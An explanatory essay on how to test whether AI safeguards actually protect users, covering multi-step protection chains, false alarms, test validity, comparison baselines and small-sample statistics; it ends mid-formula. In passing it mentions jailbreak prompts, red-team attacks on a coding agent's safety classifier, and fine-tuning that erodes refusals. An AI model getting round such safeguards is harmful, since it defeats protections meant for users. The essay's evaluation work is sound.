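# Testing whether AI safeguards work for the people who use them

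## What it means for a safeguard to work

An AI safeguard is a feature of an AI model or product meant to prevent harm to users or other people. Some safeguards are behaviours that developers train into the model. Others are part of the product around it, such as a filter that scans messages or a switch on a settings page. Developers test safeguards before release, and outside researchers and advocacy groups test them afterwards, often to find out whether a new version protects people better than the old one. However, Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) argues that the filters around language models get far less scrutiny than the models do. Testers usually report a percentage, and how closely it tracks harm to real people depends on what they measured and at what point they stopped.

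The most familiar safeguard is the refusal, as when someone asks ChatGPT for a way to injure themselves and it declines to give instructions. A refusal often comes with a crisis referral. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) shows a "Help is available" message with the number of the US crisis line, 988. A warning points out a hazard but lets the user go ahead. For example, a chatbot might answer a question about taking two medicines together and add that a pharmacist should check the combination.

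Parental alerts go to someone other than the user. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager gets a text, email or push notification when OpenAI's systems and reviewers see signs of a serious self-harm risk. Break reminders interrupt long sessions. One published by OpenAI asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Permission prompts ask the user to approve actions by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, its programming assistant Claude Code can ask for approval each time before it runs a command or changes a file.

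### From safeguard to benefit

For any of these to protect somebody, several things have to happen, in roughly this order:

1. A risky situation arises.
2. The safeguard is switched on for that user.
3. It detects the situation.
4. It responds well.
5. The user notices the response and understands it.
6. The user acts on it.
7. The harm does not happen.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out in May 2026, illustrates all seven steps. It lets an adult name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if the adult seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The feature becomes active only if the adult finds the setting and names someone, and that person accepts within a week. Then automated monitoring has to pick out the conversation, and a small team of trained reviewers has to agree that it looks serious, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. The notification gives a general reason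 and no transcript. The friend or relative then has to see the message, understand it and get in touch, and the conversation has to help. If any one step fails, the feature may not help the person in crisis.

Suppose that a crisis referral is on for everyone, and that its detector picks up 90% of the conversations in which a user is in danger. Of those detected, 80% get a good response. Of the people who get a good response, 30% do what it recommends, and for simplicity let everyone who does so come out safe. The share of dangerous situations that end in protection is then

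0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.216

or about 22%. A team that tested the response alone would report 80%, and the figure would be correct. It would also be nearly four times the share of people protected.

The multiplication also shows which improvements would help most. Improving the response from 80% to 100% would raise protection from 22% to 27%, while raising user action from 30% to 45% would raise it to 32%. If the safeguard were off for 12% of the people who needed it, protection would fall from 22% to 19%. Each rate has to be measured among the people who passed the previous step. Testers who take an action rate from another population, such as people who rang a helpline unprompted, can get a wrong answer even if they multiply correctly.

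The 30% is invented, but figures for people following up a recommendation are not much higher. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 41.9% of 654 callers to a US suicide-prevention line followed through after the line referred them to health care. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, 48.6% of 247 young users of a crisis chat said they had contacted the service or person recommended to them. All of these people had already reached out to a counsellor, so a chatbot user who sees a phone number on a screen may well be less likely to act. Among the US callers, 76.7% of those already in treatment followed through, compared with 26.1% of the rest. Some of those in treatment would presumably have gone to their next appointment without the referral, so not every follow-through counts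 as a success for it.

### The human links

Computer security has an older literature on the steps that depend on people. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor separates these steps. The user has to notice a warning, attend to it long enough to take it in, understand it, know what to do about it, and then do it. She observed that designers easily overlook the first step because the software has already displayed the warning. She cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites never tried to look for the browser's lock icon, although the browser displayed it correctly.

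Permission prompts depend even more on the user, who has to spot the danger when the software asks about routine and dangerous commands alike. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of such prompts. In an experiment for the company, 1,053 paid testers each met one prompt whose text showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A test that checked only whether the prompt appeared would have recorded the safeguard as working in all 1,053 cases. Anthropic published these figures to argue for auto mode, its automated replacement for the prompts, and the testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own code.

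A safeguard that users cannot find, understand or tolerate does not protect them, so usability is part of whether it works. Trusted Contact does nothing for people who never open the settings page, and Cranor cites studies in which most users did not understand their browsers' security symbols and pop-up warnings. As for tolerance, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

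People may find a safeguard easy to use and still not take the help it offers. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. ResourceBot was a simple rule-based program with no language model. When a participant reported some intent to kill themselves, it offered crisis services, asked what stood in the way of using them and answered the objection. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and responded 87% of the time. Participants later rated its usability at 75.6 out of 100, but none reported using a crisis service after engaging with it. Common reasons were that the service would not help, that they wanted to handle things alone, and that it took too much time or effort.

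That zero needs careful interpretation. In a pilot, the tool had appeared only twice across 369 surveys, so the researchers lowered its trigger from an intent rating above 3 out of 10 to one above 1. Some of the people who saw it may therefore not have needed a crisis line that day. With 36 people, there could also easily have been no cases even if the true rate was a few per cent. Still, anyone who measured only engagement and usability would have called ResourceBot a success.

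### Misses, false alarms and percentages

A safeguard can fail in two ways. It can fail to act when it should, which is a miss, or act when it shouldn't, which is a false alarm, such as refusing a harmless request. ChatGPT uses age detection to decide who gets its teenage protections, and the system has made both kinds of error. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode.

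Developers can usually reduce a detector's misses by making it more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reported that OpenAI made this choice for parental alerts, acknowledging that some will be false and saying that it prefers to alert. The rarer the danger, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are dangerous, and a detector misses 10% of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of the rest. It catches 90 dangerous conversations and misses 10, but it also sends 198 false alarms. More than two thirds of its alerts are wrong, even though both error rates look small. False alarms can also cause harm, since frequent warnings about minor hazards may teach people to ignore similar warnings about severe ones, as Cranor cautioned.

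Comparing two error rates brings in another ambiguity. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour, and after Anthropic had strengthened the system its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That is a fall of 5 percentage points. It is also a relative reduction of 42%, because 5 is 42% of 12. Somebody who preferred to count catches could describe the same result as a rise from 88% to 93%, which is a relative gain of about 6%. All three descriptions are accurate, and a reader needs the two starting figures to choose between them. (The 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, as Anthropic itself warns, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.)

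A percentage increase is hard to interpret without the starting figure. Coppersmith and colleagues write that an earlier trial of the method behind ResourceBot found a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. That could be a rise from 10% of people to 12.3%, from 40% to about 49%, or, if the increase is in percentage points, from 10% to 33%.

### What a score measures

Most published figures on safeguards come from a test set, a fixed collection of prompts or conversations. Testers run each one through the system and score the answers. Increasingly, they use an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) calls automated grading standard practice but notes biases, such as higher marks for apologetic wording.

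Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. A score can be consistent without being valid, like a bathroom scale that reads five kilos light every morning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about tests of language models, which can produce the same score repeatedly while covering too little of what they are supposed to cover. A valid test of crisis referrals should include prompts that disclose danger indirectly as well as bluntly, and its conversations should resemble those that people really have. Systems that score higher should also go on to leave fewer people in danger.

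Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited HELM Safety, a public suite of safety test sets, to see whether its scores measure one thing, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of the four test sets that might measure this no longer separated the models, which passed 92% to 94% of items on average. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, low enough to compare models. But in an analysis of 81 language models on 398 HarmBench items, a single underlying tendency predicted the results clearly worse than three separate ones, for direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items make up a quarter of the set, so a developer could gain up to 25 points by teaching a model not to recite song lyrics. A reader who took the score as a measure of dangerous help would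 then think the model had become much safer.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests of language models, most of them for abilities other than safety. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

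Even a valid test set can only cover detection and response, because no user is there to notice the response or act on it. Testers can extend the exchange with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person's part, but this can't show whether a real person would come to harm. Experiments with people can show whether they read and heed a warning. Trial accounts, which testers open on the live product to see what a given kind of user would encounter, show whether the safeguard was on. Production traffic, the conversations real users have with a deployed product, shows how often the danger arises but seldom what happened after the conversation ended.

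### Apparent improvement and apparent failure

An improvement to a safeguard is real if fewer people are harmed in ordinary use than would have been without it. An improvement is only apparent if the score rises because of how the test was designed, without benefiting users. The crudest way to produce an apparent improvement is to count only one kind of error. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would score 100% on a test set of only harmful requests.

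A subtler problem arises when testing stops partway along the chain. Suppose the developer of the crisis referral above rewrites its message to include everything clinicians want to see, and good responses rise from 80% to 90%. The message is now longer, so fewer people read as far as the phone number, and action falls from 30% to 25%. Protection is then 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.25, or about 20%, down from 22%, yet the developer can truthfully report a ten-point gain in good responses. A better message may also make no difference to what people do. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, describes a study in which personalised messages about people's reasons for not seeking help did not significantly raise the use of a crisis line over a standard message.

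Test design can also make a working safeguard look broken. An automated grader that requires the number 988 will fail a model that gives a user in Spain the correct Spanish helpline. Timing can distort a live test. The advocacy group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's parental alerts hardly triggered in its tests. OpenAI objected that the link between a parent's and a teenager's account takes several hours to activate, as KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reported. If the testers started their conversations within those hours, the missing alerts are not evidence about the detector, though they are still evidence about the safeguard, because a parent who links accounts on the evening of a crisis faces the same delay.

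## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison

A tester can evaluate either the detector behind ChatGPT's parental alerts or the whole feature, and the two tests need different timing. Both are worth doing, but the tester has to pick one claim and write it down before starting.

The claim "We have made the chatbot safer for people in crisis" is too vague to test. A developer could instead test whether, when adults disclose suicidal thoughts in English, switching on the crisis referral cuts the share of replies that offer no route to local help by at least five percentage points, compared with the same model with the referral off. The developer will not release the referral if the reduction is smaller or if the referral appears in more than 1% of harmless conversations. This version specifies the safeguard, the users, the harm, the comparison and the results that would change the decision.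 It also makes the test's limits clear. The test counts bad replies, so a success would not show whether anyone called the number, and it does not cover teenagers or people writing in Spanish.

The developer should set the numbers in advance because, once the results are in, it can often find some comparison on which the safeguard looks good.

### Tying a result to a decision

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give a detailed example of a decision rule in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which covers safeguards that protect other people from the user. They imagine a developer whose assistant could help someone with little expertise cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting, a definition that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes from the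 UK Ministry of Defence. Some safety cases argue that a model isn't capable enough to help cause harm, but this developer's own tests have shown that its model is, so its case depends entirely on refusals, filters and account bans. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on the example because, as it explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, developers need to know what to measure and which threshold on that measurement should decide a release.

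The central claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold T. To check it, the developer estimates the risk in three situations: with no assistant, with the assistant unprotected, and with the assistant protected. In each of them the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts expected in a year and D is the expected damage if one succeeds. The chance of success for somebody who spends time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The safeguards enter the calculation as delay. The developer pays a team to seek prohibited help from the protected assistant and records how long it takes them. Someone who would have reached a given chance of success after time t now needs t plus the delay, and some people will give up before then. The result that the developer sets against T is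 the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

In an invented example, people make 20 attempts a year, of which 1% would succeed without the assistant, 5% with the unprotected assistant and 1.5% with the protected one. That makes 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3 expected successes a year. The safeguards cut successes by 70% and remove seven eighths of what the assistant would have added, but the protected assistant still adds 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. If the developer had set its limit at 0.05 added successes a year, it should not release the product.

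Clymer and colleagues give the developer three rules. It must not release an assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold, it must keep testing after release, and if the estimate is heading past the threshold, it must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month. They call the month arbitrary, but they checked it with a simulation in which every safeguard suddenly failed, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The risk rose that slowly only because an attempt in their scenario takes weeks or months, and they accept that a month would be too slow for a harm that takes days. A conversation with a suicidal user may last an hour, so the developer of a crisis referral could adopt the threshold but would need a deadline much shorter than a month.

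Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The uncertainty is serious because a and D, which multiply everything else, come from expert judgement. The argument is still useful because it breaks into smaller claims that a critic can challenge separately, such as the claim that the paid testers are more competent, on average, than the people they stand in for.

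### Six possible comparisons

The safety case needs both an unprotected assistant and no assistant, because the two answer different questions. Testers have at least six options.

| Compared with | Question answered | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, safeguard off | How much harm does the safeguard itself prevent? | Whether to keep it |
| The previous version of the product | Are users better off than before the update? | Whether to release the update |
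| A rival safeguard on the same model | Which safeguard prevents more harm, and at what cost? | Which one to install |
| A competing product | Which product is safer for these users? | Which one to buy or allow |
| A human professional | Does the product do this task as well as a trained person? | Whether it can take over the task |
| No AI at all | Does the product add to the harm people would face anyway, or reduce it? | Whether to offer it |

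Testing a product with and without the safeguard isolates the safeguard's effect, provided nothing else changes. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial product, so they tend to compare versions, as in before-and-after testing of ChatGPT for Teens. Developers also compare versions in their announcements, as OpenAI did in its October 2025 update on sensitive conversations. These comparisons measure the combined effect of everything that changed, which is useful to a user who wants to know whether the product got better, but they don't show which change caused any improvement.

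Rival safeguards need to be compared on the same test, but published results often come from different ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two highly cited methods for keeping a model safe while somebody retrains it for a new task. The papers that introduced them used different training settings, harmful questions and automated graders, so their published scores can't show which method is better.

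Competing products are hard to rank because the order depends on the test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 through three safety tests for AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first at not completing harmful tasks, with a score of 0.89. On another test, where models had to tell dangerous records of agent behaviour from harmless ones, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. Neither result is wrong, because the tests measure different things, but a buyer who saw one would choose differently from a buyer who saw the other. Wang and colleagues had found an apparent trade-off between the two abilities when they had only seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse), but with 18 models the correlation was close to zero,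 at +0.02.

They also tested a trivial rule that labels every record "unsafe". It scored 0.690 on the test's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 real models they could score. Any safeguard test can include a rule like this, and if a safeguard can't beat it, the test provides little evidence that the safeguard works.

Comparisons with professionals depend on the conditions they worked under. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that novices using language models outscored experts on three of four sets of biology questions. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a language model or ask a colleague, which is probably not how they would handle a hard problem at work.

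### A two-by-two example

A common mistake is to change the model and the safeguard together and credit the safeguard with the whole gain. Here are the shares of harmful answers for an invented product:

| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 12% |
| New model | 10% | 8% |

The developer announces that its new, protected model gives 60% fewer harmful answers. That figure is the drop from 20%, the old model's rate with its safeguard off, to 8%. If the old product already had the safeguard on, the rate for users fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of one third. The safeguard itself removes only 20% of harmful answers on the new model, lowering the rate from 10% to 8%, compared with 40% on the old model.

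How much of the 12-point fall is due to the safeguard depends on which change the developer makes first. If it changes the model first, the model accounts for 10 points and the safeguard for 2. If it adds the safeguard first, the safeguard accounts for 8 points and the model for 4. The two effects overlap because the new model no longer gives many of the harmful answers that the safeguard used to stop. The developer can avoid choosing an order by publishing all four figures.

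The case for keeping the safeguard has changed, though the safeguard itself hasn't necessarily got worse. If it also blocks 3% of harmless requests, those false alarms used to come with 8 fewer harmful answers per 100 risky prompts, and now they come with 2 fewer. The developer should therefore fill in the same four cells for false alarms.

The smaller effect is also harder to establish. With 500 different prompts in each cell, the 12-point fall has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is clearly real. The 2-point fall has a margin of about 3.5 points, so the safeguard might have no effect on the new model. The developer would need roughly 1,600 prompts per cell to distinguish a 2-point fall from zero, although fewer may be enough if it runs the same prompts with the safeguard off and on.

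### When the gain comes from the model

In the example, the new model halved harmful answers without any help from the safeguard. Some safety scores rise simply because models become more capable, meaning better at general knowledge and reasoning. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened among the models of the time. They combined the results of 12 ordinary ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety tests.

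Scores on around half of the safety tests rose with general capability. The rank correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which grades the quality of conversation. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore raise such a safety score by training a bigger model and present the rise as safety work, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". More capable models tended to do somewhat worse at resisting attempts to talk them out of their refusals (correlations of −0.28 to −0.43), and much worse on tests that reward a model for lacking knowledge useful for weapons (−0.81 to −0.88).

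If a more capable model gives fewer harmful answers, its users are better off, whatever the cause. But the developer would be wrong to credit the safeguard, or to assume that the model is also less likely to cause other harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-2 but may still count as less safe, because it could produce weapon designs that GPT-2 could not.

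The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It can be a fair way to compare two techniques on one model, or the same model with and without a safeguard. But it can mislead when used to compare products, because Ren and colleagues found that it correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models. They doubted that researchers would keep to a rule of holding the model constant, since similar rules had broken down before, and they preferred tests whose scores don't move with capability.

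In later work, Wang and colleagues found that the link with capability can depend on how testers score a single test. On the test of dangerous and harmless records, a measure that counted both kinds of record correlated with general knowledge at 0.71, while the share of harmless records recognised correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 in their earlier test of nine models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, which is used to test for social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only bias result for new models.

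Vishnubhotla and colleagues brought the argument down to a single safeguard. They studied fine-tuning, in which somebody trains a finished model further for a particular task. This can weaken a model's refusals even when the training material is harmless. They fine-tuned four small models, with one to eight billion parameters, on tasks such as school mathematics, using a cheap standard method called LoRA. Then they applied SafeLoRA, which adjusts the result to preserve the original safety training. They asked every version 1,840 unsafe questions, had an automated grader mark the answers as harmful or not, and also measured accuracy on the new task. For mathematics, two of the models came out like this:

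| Version | Qwen-4B: accuracy | Qwen-4B: harmful answers | Llama-8B: accuracy | Llama-8B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.7% | 27.0% | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Fine-tuned, no safeguard | 72.8% | 8.5% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 79.1% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 78.1% | 6.6% | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The Qwen-4B results are close to the invented example. The most accurate SafeLoRA version gives 74% fewer harmful answers than the original model, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of that reduction. Compared with the model fine-tuned without the safeguard, the reduction is 18%. For Llama-8B, a comparison with the original model understates the effect of SafeLoRA. It cuts harmful answers by 38% compared with the original model and by 54% compared with the model fine-tuned without the safeguard.

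The accuracy columns matter too, because someone who looked only at harm would pick the safest Llama-8B version, which loses nearly all of the mathematics that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The most accurate version keeps the mathematics and is almost as safe. The comparison also favors the safest versions, because the researchers chose them for their low harm scores and chose the unprotected models for accuracy.

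A model that has lost ability can also be mistaken for one that has become less safe. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-4B tended to answer unsafe questions with a single letter, and the grader marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The unprotected version had a harm rate of 48.7% and the safest SafeLoRA version 4.5%, but part of that gap probably comes from the misgraded replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety. Their evidence comes from small models, one safeguard and English prompts, and the results were mixed. When they fine-tuned Qwen-8B on a set of harder science questions, SafeLoRA made it less accurate and raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.7% to 6.6% in the safest version and 9.7% in the most accurate one.

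### Comparing with no AI

All of these tests start from a model that somebody is already using. A comparison with people who have no AI shows how much of the harm, or of the ability to cause it, would exist anyway. When such an experiment measures how much access to AI improves people's performance, researchers call it a human uplift study.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and 76 to have access to the internet with language models blocked. Four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second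 (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference well within chance.

One of the three tasks, growing cells, shows more clearly what the second group adds. Among participants with language models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with the internet alone. Without the second group, readers could easily have credited the models with all of the first group's success. At face value, the models account for 13.5 points, so a safeguard that blocked all their help would have lowered the success rate by about a fifth. Even that difference is uncertain (P = 0.059). The gap was larger and statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session, and the researchers might have presented it as their main result if they had not registered their main outcome in advance.

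The trial could have missed a real benefit from language models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core sequence, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that access to the models multiplied success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

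Zhang and colleagues also used the internet without language models as the comparison, but gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the laboratory trial, since answering questions about an experiment doesn't require manual skill. Neither study measured the effect of safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters switched off. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite safeguards, but no group used models without safeguards. To find out what the safeguards prevented, a trial would need all three of Clymer and colleagues' situations.

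Keeping a group of people away from AI is also getting harder. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run such studies or were running them in mid-2025. (Two of the interviewers also worked on the laboratory trial.) One practitioner expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because a control group can't easily get the drug but can open a chatbot. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. The practitioners also described comparison groups that ranged from people with basic internet search to people with access to human experts, so "uplift" may not mean the same thing in every study. One noted that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, and that any gain is relative to the tools people already had.

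The AI can change during a study too. A cybersecurity practitioner saw the same model begin to refuse many more requests after an update, so people who took part in different months were not testing the same thing. Over longer periods, the comparison also changes as freely available models improve and AI spreads into everyday software. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem because each step looks small while the total change is large. For example, if a company accepts a new version whenever its risk is no more than 10% above the previous version's, the risk can more than double in eight releases without any test failing.

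Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners want researchers to state which earlier tool or way of working the AI replaces, and to choose a comparison that fits the decision being made. A developer could also compare each release with both a fixed early version and the latest one. Outside researchers could do this only if companies kept old versions available to them, and several interviewees had trouble finding out which version they were testing.

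## Choosing the test cases

The developer of the crisis referral now has a claim and a comparison, and needs conversations to test them on. It can sample users' real conversations, ask clinicians to write some, or collect ones that earlier models handled badly. This choice can change a score more than updating the model does.

In October 2025, OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version gave acceptable answers to between 93% and 97% of them, depending on the topic, and the October version did 1 to 3 points better. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported scores of 68% for the August version and 85%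 for the October version on an adaptation of the same test. The scores were probably lower because OpenAI had removed the prompts that all its models consistently handled safely. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this change and reports the same 85%.

Removing easy prompts makes an improvement look larger in percentage points. If an old model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts and a new one fails 30, the failure rate falls from 5% to 3%. Without 900 of the prompts that both models pass, the rate falls from 50% to 30%. The improvement grows from 2 points to 20, but the relative reduction stays at 40%. The relative reduction is therefore easier to interpret on hard cases, provided that nobody picked the cases because one of the two models had failed them.

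### Where cases come from

To learn how often a product fails in ordinary use, testers need a sample of ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI took conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. OpenAI then labelled the replies automatically. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's turns would be flagged as potentially breaking OpenAI's harassment policy, before any other safeguards acted. On OpenAI's set of difficult harassment prompts, the model failed 17.8% of the time. The ratio of the two rates doesn't measure how much harder the difficult prompts are, because the 0.056% is a share of all turns, most of which presumably have nothing to do with harassment.

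Even a broad sample can give the wrong rate. OpenAI checked its method by having the previous model answer its old conversations again, and the results differed from what that model had done in production. The company calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. A random sample also contains few dangerous conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so 10,000 messages chosen at random would include about five. A developer can search its traffic for more, but will then test only the kinds of conversation its search can find.

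Experts can write conversations that a search would miss. For *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical psychologist wrote 14 of them, including one with a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the chatbot and one with a 17-year-old who has a history of self-harm. Each has ten fixed user messages in which the distress builds in a planned order, so testers know exactly when a model should have detected it. Testers can use such a set to find which kinds of disclosure a model misses, but not to estimate how often a product fails, because nobody knows how many real users resemble the invented ones.

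Past failures are the most efficient source of test cases. If a model fails once in 1,000 conversations, a tester needs thousands of random conversations to find a handful of failures, whereas a collection of old failures tests the weak points directly. Such a collection works well for checking whether an update fixed a known problem and whether the problem returns in a later version. But testers can learn little from it about ordinary use, and it can favour one of the models being compared.

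OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports factual errors on three sets of test cases: prompts typical of conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI found significant improvements on all three. If only the flagged conversations had improved, readers would have had reason to suspect that OpenAI had patched old mistakes without making the model more accurate. OpenAI warns that none of the sets shows how often the model makes errors in ordinary use, because it chose all three to be difficult.

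In one test, OpenAI uses scores on difficult prompts to estimate gender stereotyping in ordinary use. The test has over 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI chose them to be ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides each new model's score by ten. This estimate is accurate only if the prompts are also ten times as difficult for the new model, which may not be true if its weaknesses differ from GPT-4o-mini's.

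### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose that the crisis referral handles all n test cases correctly. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a tester can rule out any rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate left standing satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

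p ≈ 3/n

A perfect score on 100 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and a perfect score on 1,000 cases with up to about 0.3%. For a product used by 100,000 people in danger each year, 0.3% would mean 300 bad replies. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. The same rule applies when a test finds no successes, so ResourceBot's zero among 36 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

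Readers sometimes can't tell from a published score how small the test set is. OpenAI doesn't give the sizes of most of its sets, but it reports scores to three decimal places, which is enough to work out a minimum size. In November and December 2025, every model it listed scored 0.931, 0.966 or 1.000 on handling personal data. The smallest set that can produce these scores has 29 prompts, with two, one or no failures. If the set really is that small, the true failure rate of a model with a perfect score could be as high as about 10% on prompts of that kind.

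Rewording 50 conversations twenty times each produces 1,000 prompts but far fewer than 1,000 independent cases. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* has the same problem. It ran each of its 14 conversations five times per model and treated the resulting 70 runs as the sample in its statistical tests. The repeats show how consistent a model is on those 14 conversations, but little about how it would handle others. Even if a model had got all 70 right, its failure rate across similar conversations could still be about 20%.

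The rule also applies only to the population that the cases came from and to failures that the grader can recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its tests for unwanted behaviour by the model itself does not establish reliability across settings.

### How collecting failures distorts a comparison

Language models answer with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a good response on one try and a bad one on the next. For example, a model might fail each of 1,000 prompts on 20% of tries. If a developer runs each prompt once and saves the failures as a test set, the set will contain about 200 prompts. The model's initial score on it is 0%, because the developer kept only failures. When the developer runs the same model on the set again, it fails about 20% of the prompts, or 40, so its score rises to about 80% even though the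 model hasn't changed.

The model still fails as often as it did before. If the developer also reran the 800 prompts it had thrown away, about 160 of them would now fail, bringing the total back to 200. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the size of the effect varies too. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, it enters the set with probability pᵢ and then fails again with probability pᵢ. The share of the set that should fail on a second run is therefore

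Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ

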